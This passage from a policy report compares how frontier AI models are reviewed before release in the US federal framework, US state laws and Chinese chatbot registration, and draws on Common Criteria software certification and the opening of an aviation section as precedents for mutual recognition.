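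The officials' language partly supports him. When the Fable 5 controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He was describing the end of an export restriction, but a developer could understandably conclude that its next model needs approval too. In late July, Hess (2026) listed whether the review was truly voluntary among the open questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

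Secret criteria are hardest on companies that weren't at the meeting. A start-up might sell a model to banks, for example. If a bank asks whether the model has passed the federal review, the start-up can't answer because it doesn't know whether the review covers its model or how to apply. The bank may then buy from OpenAI to be safe. Small and open-source developers told Nolan they feared that customers would come to treat closed models as "government-approved". Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

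There is a good security argument for keeping the hacking tests secret, as there is for other tests of dangerous abilities. Publishing them would also show hostile states which weaknesses American agencies consider most serious. But these reasons don't justify keeping the rest of the framework secret. Learner drivers don't know the test route beforehand, but they do know what the test covers, how many mistakes they may make and how to apply again. The government could likewise keep the test questions classified and publish who decides, by when, on what grounds and how a company can appeal.

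The critics mostly propose changes to this procedure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for AI rules, wants the rulebook made public. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wants a civilian agency in charge so that outsiders can question its decisions. Some reformers would prefer a full federal licence. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

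Anthropic has also proposed criteria for the narrower question of how seriously to take a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale that scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it

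On Anthropic's account of the facts, the Amazon finding would get low marks on at least the first two of the four scores. This result suits Anthropic, whose scale would have cleared its own model. Still, officials who disagreed would have to say which score was wrong, and other experts could check it. A regulator in another country could use the same four scores and set its own limit.

### The White House accord

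The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company monitors its own models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team checks whether this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process.

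None of the four layers is a government review before release, so the accord doesn't seem to replace the August framework or make it compulsory. It also creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as telling companies to police themselves.

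The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that date. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge the audit, because the accord names no common auditor or test method. Six auditors could approve six sets of internal rules even if one company's rules were far weaker than another's.

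In December 2026, a developer can still legally ignore both the framework and the accord, but the largest companies have good reasons to cooperate. Anthropic has publicly promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power to test them. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's models. These pressures are strongest on the few companies that depend on Washington's goodwill, and they could change with the next president.

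### What the states require

California took a more open approach in 2025 when it passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers have to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they also have to publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators, but they don't have to wait for a response before releasing it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

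*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. This should produce evidence for later laws without fixing rules too early in a field that changes quickly. The weakness is that a company can write itself an easy framework. If it promises two weeks of testing by outside experts, it has to deliver them, but it can instead promise very little and comply with almost no effort.

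New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. It makes sense to regulate auditors as well as developers, since a company that picks and pays its auditor can otherwise choose a lenient one.

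An audit under state audit laws mainly examines the company. The auditor can check whether staff ran the tests that the company promised in its framework, whether anyone acted on the results and whether incident reports went out on time. The federal review examines one model shortly before release. Neither can replace the other, since a model can be dangerous even if the company followed every step of a weak framework, and a good test result in August is little evidence of how the company behaved in March.

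### Can one audit satisfy several states?

A developer can probably use most of the same work in every state. It has one set of safety practices, and it can publish one framework that meets the strictest requirements. An auditor who has read the test records and interviewed the staff doesn't need to do so again for each state. If a developer establishes on 1 March that an incident meets the definitions in both New York and California, it has until 4 March to tell New York and normally until 16 March to tell California. It could send both states the same report by 4 March, as long as the report covers both sets of questions.

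Each state's law determines whether it accepts the resulting certificate or audit report. An auditor might be independent enough for Illinois but not for California, for example because the firm also advises the developer on security. States could also require audits to cover different periods, or require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate as well as whether the company followed it. Without a clause that accepts another state's audit, a company would have to plan one audit around all the rules without knowing whether each state would accept it.

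American states have solved a similar problem for insurance companies, which often sell policies in dozens of states. The state where an insurer is based examines its finances, and other states can accept that examination if the first state's insurance department is accredited by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. This resembles certifying countries, but on a smaller scale and among officials who already know one another. It could work for AI audits too, though most of the leading developers are based in California, so the other states would rely largely on California's regulator.

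The auditors that the six companies promised under the accord to hire by the end of 2026 will start a year or more before the first Illinois audits. If they use a common method that state officials find credible, the states may adopt it. If each company agrees on its own method with its auditor, the states will have to start again, and the companies will probably complain about duplication.

### Where a federal rule can replace a state one

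SB 53 allows a narrow form of reliance on federal rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires incident reports at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rule meets its California reporting duty by complying with that rule. The state keeps control because it decides which federal rules qualify. The clause covers only incident reports, so a company still has to publish its own framework. The August framework is a poor candidate for designation because, as far as is publicly known, it deals with access before release rather than incident reports.

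Congress could override state laws. Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily suspend certain state AI laws. That would give developers one set of rules. But if the law suspended Illinois's audit requirement and the federal framework had no equivalent, companies could avoid their first compulsory audits.

Trahan is now reworking her FRONTIER Act, a bill for civilian oversight of frontier AI. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, but Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and may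 advance the bill without him.

A federal minimum of this kind would leave some differences between states. If Congress required incident reports within five days, that rule would override California's usual 15-day limit, but New York could keep its 72-hour limit. The comparison is harder when a state law allows more time for reports than the federal law but also requires an annual audit that the federal law lacks. If judges compared the laws as a whole, the state might keep both rules, but if they compared them duty by duty, it would keep only the audit. The drafters would need to specify which comparison applies, or developers could spend years in court before they knew which audits were required.

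## China: registration before public release

A company must register a chatbot with the Chinese government before offering it to the public in China, whereas American developers can legally skip the federal review. The Chinese requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. It is closer to pre-market approval than any rule for chatbots in the EU or the United States. The registration tests mostly check what a model says, so a foreign government worried about cyber-attacks or biological weapons would learn little from them.

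### Who has to register

The 2023 draft of the Measures would have required every company to apply for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final version requires this only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that could change what people think or help them organise. Regulators seem to read the phrase broadly, since Apple needed to register even the phone features that rewrite emails and summarise notifications.

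The final article doesn't explicitly require the assessment before launch, but regulators treat it as a condition of launch. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, calls the assessment a pivotal step for entering the market.

The Measures exempt research and business tools that don't serve the public. A bank can therefore let its analysts use an unregistered model, but it can't offer that model to its customers. Selling access through a programming interface also counts as providing a service under the Measures, so a developer can't avoid the rules that way. If an app maker uses the interface to serve the public, someone must have registered the model.

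### From application to registration number

Suppose a company in Chengdu has trained its own model and wants to launch a homework chatbot. It applies to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The application includes a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside body. It also gives officials access to the chatbot so they can test it with questions. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the application to the CAC, which does its own checks and issues a registration number.

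A second company that builds an app on the Chengdu model has an easier task. Apps that simply call a registered model need only a local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. By the end of October, 955 apps had a local registration. Each local office relies on the national decision about the underlying model, much as one country might rely on another's. Apps already in use must show users the model's name and registration number.

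### What the standard demands

The company's assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but it is meant to support registration, so applicants have little reason to ignore it. The standard sets three main tests of a model's answers.

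| Test | Questions the company must prepare | Questions in the test sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

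The last test stops a model from passing by refusing every sensitive question. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. A chatbot that refuses to discuss Chinese history would fail, so the developer has to train it to give acceptable answers.

The 90% rule applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes an answer, so the result is more informative about the model than a test of the finished chatbot would be. But companies write their own questions and update them at least once a month, so two models that both score 93% may have answered quite different questions.

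The pass mark also applies to the average score across all questions. Suppose a company prepares 2,000 questions, of which 50 concern incitement to separatism, and its model answers all 50 badly. This lowers its score by only 2.5 percentage points, so it can still pass. Officials would presumably object when they questioned the model themselves. An average would be even less suitable for biological weapons, because a single correct answer to someone who intends harm could be enough to cause a disaster.

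### Political content or dangerous capability?

The 31 risks fall into five groups, and the standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, extremism and pornography | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age | 9 | 450 |
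| Commercial violations, such as copying and leaking trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of people's rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | 140 |
| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine | 2 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company chooses how to divide the remaining 870 or more. Political content therefore makes up a smaller share of the compulsory questions than the regime's reputation suggests. It has more weight in the refusal test, which has to cover only the first two groups, and in the list of blocked keywords, which needs twice as many entries for each risk in the first group as for each kind of discrimination.

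None of the 31 risks is about helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer, or about a model escaping its operators' control. A tester could include a question about nerve gas under terrorism or harm to people's health, but the answer would show only whether the model responds to a plain request, not what it could do with tools and several hours to work, which the American and British institutes try to measure. Zou's *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* likewise finds that the Measures focus particularly on the safety of information content.

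In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI has an interest in such a result, and it ran the downloaded weights without the filters of DeepSeek's own chatbot. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that China's rules don't require developers to train their models to resist this kind of misuse.

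Rules since 2025 have mostly extended regulation of content and how chatbots treat people. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated material. Separate rules for chatbots that imitate people took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), companies may not design such chatbots to make users dependent or to replace their real relationships.

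Chinese authorities have shown some signs of interest in dangerous capabilities. In September 2025, a standards committee published a governance framework that discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance, not a condition for registration. In July 2026, when the CAC reported on a campaign against abuses of AI, it credited the developer MiniMax with blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software. The same month, the government's planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law. That law could add tests of dangerous capabilities to registration.

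### How many services, and how long they wait

The CAC had registered 748 services by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By the end of October 2026 the total was 1,245, so average monthly registrations rose from about 37 in 2025 to about 50 in 2026. These figures count services, not models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

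Beijing has registered more models than anywhere else in China. In February 2026, city officials said the average wait for registration had fallen from four months to two after they began advising applicants individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The officials were reporting on their own performance, and the average probably excludes companies that gave up. The improvement is still plausible, because early applicants had to work out what the regulator wanted.

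The CAC's notices list only the services that succeed, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't clear. The company asked its competitors for advice, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt, but the process took months. Applicants evidently can't learn everything they need to know from the published pass marks. Baidu, one of the first companies to get approval, introduced its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August.

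Some companies don't register. The 2026 campaign targeted unregistered services, along with weak filters and missing labels. In its first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents for various violations. Huawei added a registration check to its app store, which makes it harder for unregistered apps to reach users.

A registered company doesn't seem to wait for approval again each time it improves its model. The standard requires it to repeat its own assessment after an important update, but the CAC recorded only one change to an existing registration in September and October 2026. Developers of the more than a thousand registered services must have made far more updates than that. Updating without new approval keeps delays down, but a registration from 2024 may be badly out of date.

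### Apple's long wait

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, reached American iPhones in October 2024. A month later, a senior CAC official said foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" in China unless they worked with local ones, according to a Financial Times report cited in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). The official said approval would be simple for device makers that used Chinese models the regulator had already approved.

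Apple took more than a year to register Apple Intelligence in China. It began submitting parts of the system in early 2025, and China paused the review that June, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*. The Financial Times linked the pause to the trade dispute with the United States. The Cyberspace Administration of China registered the service in July 2026, with Alibaba and Baidu supplying models. The announcement gave no launch date, according to Business Standard's *Apple Intelligence AI service cleared for use on iPhones in China* (2026). In November, Apple extended the registration to tablets and laptops, according to a headline on the page for Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

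The regulator may not have treated Apple worse than its Chinese rivals. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that Huawei, Xiaomi, three other Chinese phone makers and Samsung got their registrations on the same day, and that these were the first for models made for phones. But Chinese brands had already been selling phones with AI features for years. If the trade dispute did cause the pause, that part of Apple's delay did not improve safety.

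The phone rules also show why a Chinese approval may not transfer to other countries. The standard requires a model that runs on a device to check its output against blocked keywords and to keep safety logs that can be uploaded or exported. Apple has no reason to include either feature in iPhones sold in France, so the Chinese registration covers a version that isn't sold there.

### Could another country use a Chinese registration?

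The public register shows foreign regulators that a named company's service satisfied the CAC, but it doesn't include the test questions or scores. The assessment report would be more useful. If the company shared it, a regulator in Brazil, for example, could reuse its evidence about privacy or discrimination. Accepting the registration itself would also mean accepting Chinese limits on political speech.

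The Measures offer no way to submit a foreign test report in place of the Chinese assessment. A good result on an American hacking test would cover little of what the CAC assesses. The WTO duty on equivalent assessments would hardly help, because a test that omits separatism is not equivalent to one that covers it. The simple route that the CAC official described to foreign companies depends on China having already approved a Chinese model.

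China signed neither of the autumn's declarations on frontier AI and is building its own international body. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan signed both this agreement and the September call for control of frontier models. The organisation could eventually spread Chinese test methods, but its stated aims are cooperation and coordinated governance. Mutual recognition would need much more detailed rules.

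Open weights are a bigger gap for other countries. The Measures regulate services in China, so a developer doesn't seem to need to register just to publish a model's weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large open model, in July 2026. Moonshot has to register any chatbot based on K3 that it offers to the Chinese public. But someone in Lagos who downloads the weights gets the model without the chatbot's filters, and no Chinese official needs to have tested that version for its ability to attack computers.

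### The official case and its critics

The Measures' stated aims include the healthy development of generative AI, national security and the protection of citizens' rights (Article 1, in the translation from Digital Policy Alert's *China*). A state research centre calls the approach "inclusive yet cautious", according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026). The article reports that the number of users rose from 602 million at the end of 2025 to more than 700 million by June 2026.

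Registration clearly hasn't prevented rapid adoption, but Chinese users might have had better services sooner without it, and the figures can't show whether they would have. Users can't easily switch to foreign services, partly because companies such as OpenAI don't offer theirs in China. One advantage of the regime is that its main pass marks are public, whereas an American developer can't read the criteria for the federal review.

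Critics object mainly to what the regime protects. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) argues that the government now builds political requirements into AI systems, beyond its older censorship of media and websites. A shorter wait or a clearer explanation of failures wouldn't answer this objection. The standard supports the critics' description because it directs developers to filter training data and to make content safety a main measure of quality during training. A model trained this way can still reflect these political requirements when people abroad download it, even though their governments never asked for them.

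## Secure software: the Common Criteria arrangement

No country has agreed to accept another's certificate for a frontier model, but more than 30 governments accept one another's certificates for secure software and hardware. The certificates follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating firewalls, operating systems, smart cards and other products with security functions. The United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom signed the first recognition arrangement in October 1998. The arrangement is the closest precedent for a shared AI certificate because it also covers software that companies keep changing and attackers keep studying.

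Companies can usually sell a firewall without a certificate and need one mainly for government customers. Since July 2002, for example, US agencies have had to buy evaluated products for systems that hold classified information or support intelligence work. A slow evaluation therefore delays sales to some buyers, but the company can still sell the product to others in the meantime.

### A firewall goes through evaluation

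Suppose a company in Ottawa wants to sell version 5.0 of its firewall to government departments in Canada, Germany and Japan. It first writes a security target, a document that identifies the product, the threats it should withstand, its security functions and the conditions it needs to work safely. In this document, the company might claim that the firewall blocks any traffic its owner has not allowed and logs every change to its settings, and might assume that the owner keeps the firewall in a locked room.

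The company can base its target on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one class of product. Buyers can then compare the firewall with others that meet the same profile.

The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which set how thoroughly the laboratory checks the claims. The table summarises them from *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The last column shows what the recognition arrangement has covered since its members revised it in 2014.

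| Level | What the evaluators check | Do other members have to accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Whether the functions work as specified, and the user guidance | Yes |
| EAL2 | Also the product's basic structure | Yes |
| EAL3 | Also some of the company's test results and its search for obvious vulnerabilities | Only under a jointly written profile |
| EAL4 | Also the design, with an independent search for obvious vulnerabilities | Only under a jointly written profile |
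| EAL5 | Also resistance to moderately capable attackers | No |
| EAL6 | Also resistance to highly capable attackers | No |
| EAL7 | Also a formal, mathematical description of the design, and all the company's test results | No |

A higher level means that the evaluators checked the claims more thoroughly, not that the company claimed more. An EAL4 firewall may have fewer security functions than an EAL2 one.

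The company then hires an accredited laboratory and negotiates a price. The laboratory studies the design documents, tests the firewall and looks for weaknesses. If it finds a flaw, the company can fix it or remove the flawed feature from the security target. The laboratory sends a confidential report to the national certifying body, here the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The Centre reviews the work, issues the certificate and publishes a shorter report. Germany and Japan can accept the certificate without testing the firewall again.

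The certificate confirms only the claims in the security target. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns buyers that it is neither an endorsement nor a warranty. The claims can be narrow. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites a certified network camera whose evaluation rested on the assumption that attackers could not connect anything to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network interface, where most buyers would expect an attack. An EAL4 certificate for a version of Windows similarly rested on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile.

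### Who issues certificates and who only accepts them

Some members issue certificates and accept those of others, while the rest only accept them. In 2006, nine of the 22 members issued certificates, and by March 2023 there were 18 issuers, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. New Zealand stopped issuing them in November 2022, and Cyprus joined in July 2025 as a country that only accepts them. Only accepting certificates makes sense for a small country because it gets a wide choice of evaluated products without paying for its own certifying body, but it has to trust evaluations it had no part in.

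Before a new certifying body can issue recognised certificates, experts from other members watch it supervise a real evaluation. Common Criteria (2004) describes this "shadow certification", in which at least two experts prepare, visit the certifier and write a report. Existing certifiers also undergo periodic assessments. The experts examine how the certifier supervises its laboratories, so they could miss a laboratory that follows the procedure but is poor at finding flaws.

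Without recognition, a company would probably skip most small countries rather than pay for a new evaluation in each, so their governments would have fewer products to choose from.

### Why the members cut back recognition in 2014

The original arrangement covered certificates up to EAL4. The revised one, which took effect on 8 September 2014, covers ordinary certificates only up to EAL2, along with checks of how a company handles reports of flaws, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity authority. Members don't have to accept certificates for more thorough evaluations unless the product meets a collaborative protection profile, which governments, companies and laboratories from several countries write together. Certificates from before the change stayed valid abroad.

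If the Ottawa company got an EAL4 certificate without such a profile, Germany would only have to accept it up to EAL2. The general description of EAL4 leaves a lot to the laboratory's judgement, so two EAL4 certificates can rest on quite different work, whereas a joint profile can specify the tests for one type of product. The members gave up some depth to get results they could compare more easily. Getting comparable results is also the main difficulty with shared AI tests.

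Members can also refuse a certificate for a product that will protect classified information. A similar exception in a European agreement removes the duty to recognise a certificate "in respect of that application only" (SOG-IS, *Accord SOG IS de 1999*, 1999). Germany could therefore use the Ottawa firewall in its tax offices but reject it for a network that carries military secrets.

Governments have generally trusted fewer countries when the stakes were higher. The European agreement, SOG-IS, had fewer members than the worldwide one but recognised more thorough evaluations. According to BSI, it initially recognised only the German, French, British and Dutch certifying bodies for smart cards, which people use to pay and prove their identity. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) had to do any testing above EAL4 itself.

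### What a certificate costs in time and money

Janovsky and colleagues estimate that Common Criteria certification costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and takes months or years. These figures are rough, and detailed ones are scarce. In 2006, laboratories told GAO that companies needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could begin. Companies that kept their documents up to date were faster the next time.

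Companies and laboratories also measured the time differently. Companies counted from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it, while laboratories counted from signing the contract to finishing the tests. The companies' figure is more relevant to how long customers wait, but it can overstate the delay. If a company prepares its documents while it is still writing the software, those six months needn't postpone anything. One company that GAO visited had started its evaluation before releasing the product.

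Some of the delay came from finished reports waiting for reviewers, which did nothing to make the products safer. In the 2005 fiscal year, the American certifying body, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), lost about ten of the experts who review laboratories' work. New reviewers needed one to two years of training, and by February 2006, 142 products were in evaluation.

France and Germany have tried to limit the delay with a simpler type of certificate, for which evaluators get a fixed amount of time. The two countries recognise each other's certificates of this type under an agreement published by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Evaluators may miss flaws they would have found with another month, but the company knows when it will get an answer.

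Long evaluations also leave buyers with old software. Of the 18 agencies in GAO's survey that had bought evaluated products, ten complained that the versions on the American list were not the latest, and seven couldn't find some products they needed on the list. If the Ottawa company released version 5.1 while the laboratory was still testing 5.0, a department that insisted on a certificate would have to buy the older version.

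### Did certification make software safer?

NIAP officials told GAO that an average evaluation led to two or three fixes, and six of the seven companies GAO visited said that evaluations had improved how they developed products. But NIAP had never measured whether its programme worked. The laboratories had records of the flaws they found and the fixes companies made, but confidentiality agreements made it hard for NIAP to collect those records.

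Jonathan Shapiro, then a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, accepted that evaluation had benefits but thought it was not cost-effective, according to Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007). GAO's figures can't show whether he was right. Two or three fixes could be worth far more than the evaluation costs if one stops attackers from taking over a firewall, or very little if they only correct the manual.

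Janovsky and colleagues matched 5,356 certificates with a public database of vulnerabilities. They found 3,114 known vulnerabilities in 362 products. About 59% became public after the product received its certificate. The rest were already public, although some companies may have fixed them before the evaluation. The most common types of flaw resembled those in open-source software.

They also used rank correlation to check whether products at higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. This measure runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no consistent relationship. Assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02). Its correlation with average severity was −0.28, so vulnerabilities tended to be somewhat less severe in products with higher levels.

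This is weak evidence that stricter evaluation prevents the worst flaws, because products at different levels also differ in other ways. A simple device that does one job is easier to evaluate at a high level than an operating system, and it probably has fewer serious flaws anyway. Researchers search popular products more closely than obscure ones. The study left smart cards out of this analysis because the database records few of their vulnerabilities. It didn't compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, which would be a better test of whether certification helps.

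Companies pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, as they do with the EU's notified bodies. Janovsky and colleagues think this encourages laboratories to pass products that should fail.

### When many products share one flaw

In 2017 researchers disclosed a flaw, known as ROCA, in a software library for Infineon's security chips. The library generated weak keys, so an attacker could work out some users' secret keys from their public ones. Some affected products had certificates at high assurance levels.

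Estonia's national identity cards used the faulty library. An incident report went to all EU countries in June, but it named two products from another company that used the same library. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the Estonian government didn't learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

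The researchers' software later linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 others that referred to them. A product's certificate often relies on an earlier certificate for one of its parts, so a mistake in evaluating one chip can affect passports and bank cards in many countries. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) found about a dozen components on which at least 10% of all certified products relied. Applications built on a frontier model would depend on its certificate in the same way. A public register of which applications use which model would help governments avoid Estonia's problem.

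### Patches after certification

Suppose someone finds a serious flaw in the Ottawa company's firewall, and the company releases a patch, version 5.0.1, two days later. The certificate still covers only version 5.0. A department must then choose between running an uncertified version and staying vulnerable until the new one is certified. Many certificates on the official list, Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, last five years, long enough for this to happen many times.

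The Common Criteria have a procedure for changes to a certified product, called assurance continuity. The company sends the certifying body its analysis of what the change affects. If the change is minor, the certifying body can extend the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. A major change requires a new evaluation, though the laboratory may be able to reuse some of its earlier work.

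This procedure doesn't always lead to prompt fixes. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 such extensions for products in which a vulnerability had become public after certification. In one case, the company left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. In another, the company fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although they had been public before the product was certified. Several companies argued that a vulnerability was outside the part of the product that the laboratory had evaluated, but their reasons were in confidential reports.

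### The EU's own scheme

The EU now has its own certification scheme, the EUCC, based on the Common Criteria. It replaces SOG-IS, whose rules 17 EU countries already used, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Launches First Cybersecurity Certification for Digital Products*. A single EU regulation sets the rules, and companies can convert their old certificates after checks against any new requirements. The change also matters outside Europe because the EU issues over 60% of the roughly 350 Common Criteria certificates awarded worldwide each year, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission launches EU cybersecurity certification scheme for ICT products*.

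Certifiers have been able to issue EUCC certificates since 27 February 2025. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, announced in *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025) that France had issued the first two. One was for a Thales smart card for the devices that record lorry drivers' hours.

The scheme has two levels, "substantial" and "high", and both governments and private companies can issue certificates. atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate* describes a "substantial" certificate that a private certifier issued for version 8.7.1 of a program that permanently deletes files. Governments keep more control at the "high" level. Under its terms, Combitech (2026), a private Swedish certifier, needs the state authority's approval before it issues a "high" certificate.

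According to FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, countries outside the EU have to accept a private certifier's work under the worldwide arrangement only if a public body licenses the certifier and oversees each certificate. The EU can therefore add private certifiers to shorten the wait at home, but companies that want recognition abroad may still have to wait for a government official.

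The EUCC also handles patches more flexibly. A company can have its process for making and installing patches evaluated along with the product. If it later finds a critical vulnerability, it can release the fix immediately while the laboratory re-evaluates the product. In December 2025 the EU amended the scheme's rules on assurance continuity and on certifying a whole series of products, according to ENISA.

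### What frontier AI could borrow

The EUCC's approach to patches would suit some changes to frontier models. If a developer discovers that users can get around a filter, it should be able to fix the filter at once and have a laboratory test the fix afterwards. Regulators would need to define what counts as urgent, because developers might otherwise use this route for ordinary upgrades. The approach would work less well for further training, because the effects of training are hard to predict.

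A certificate for a model would also need something like a security target. It could state, for example, that the laboratory tested whether a user without special training could get help with a cyber-attack, but did not test what the model could do with hacking tools. A narrow claim can still be useful to a foreign regulator that reads it. But if developers write the claims themselves, they have a reason to leave out the tests they expect to fail, as the camera's evaluation left out attacks from its own network. Regulators could prevent this by writing a joint profile that every developer has to follow.

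Governments would be more reluctant to rely on one another's tests for the most serious risks. The worldwide arrangement can exclude classified uses and still be valuable, because governments buy many firewalls for ordinary offices. But cyber-attacks and weapons are the main reason governments want frontier models tested before release, so an agreement that excluded those risks might save developers little time. The smart-card agreement suggests that a few countries with skilled laboratories can share more demanding evaluations, but even Britain and the United States have each run their own tests on the same frontier models.

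## Aircraft: one approval accepted abroad, and the 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely on one another's approvals even though a mistake can kill hundreds of people. After the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) checks parts of that approval and accepts the rest. This spares the manufacturer a second full programme of tests. This reliance also helped Boeing's 737 MAX enter service around the world with a fault that led to the deaths of 346 people.

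### From requirements to a type certificate

A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft, and every aircraft the manufacturer builds under the certificate has to match that design. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes similar approval for frontier AI, describes the American procedure for type certification. ICAO's audits check how well a government oversees aviation, not whether a design is safe.

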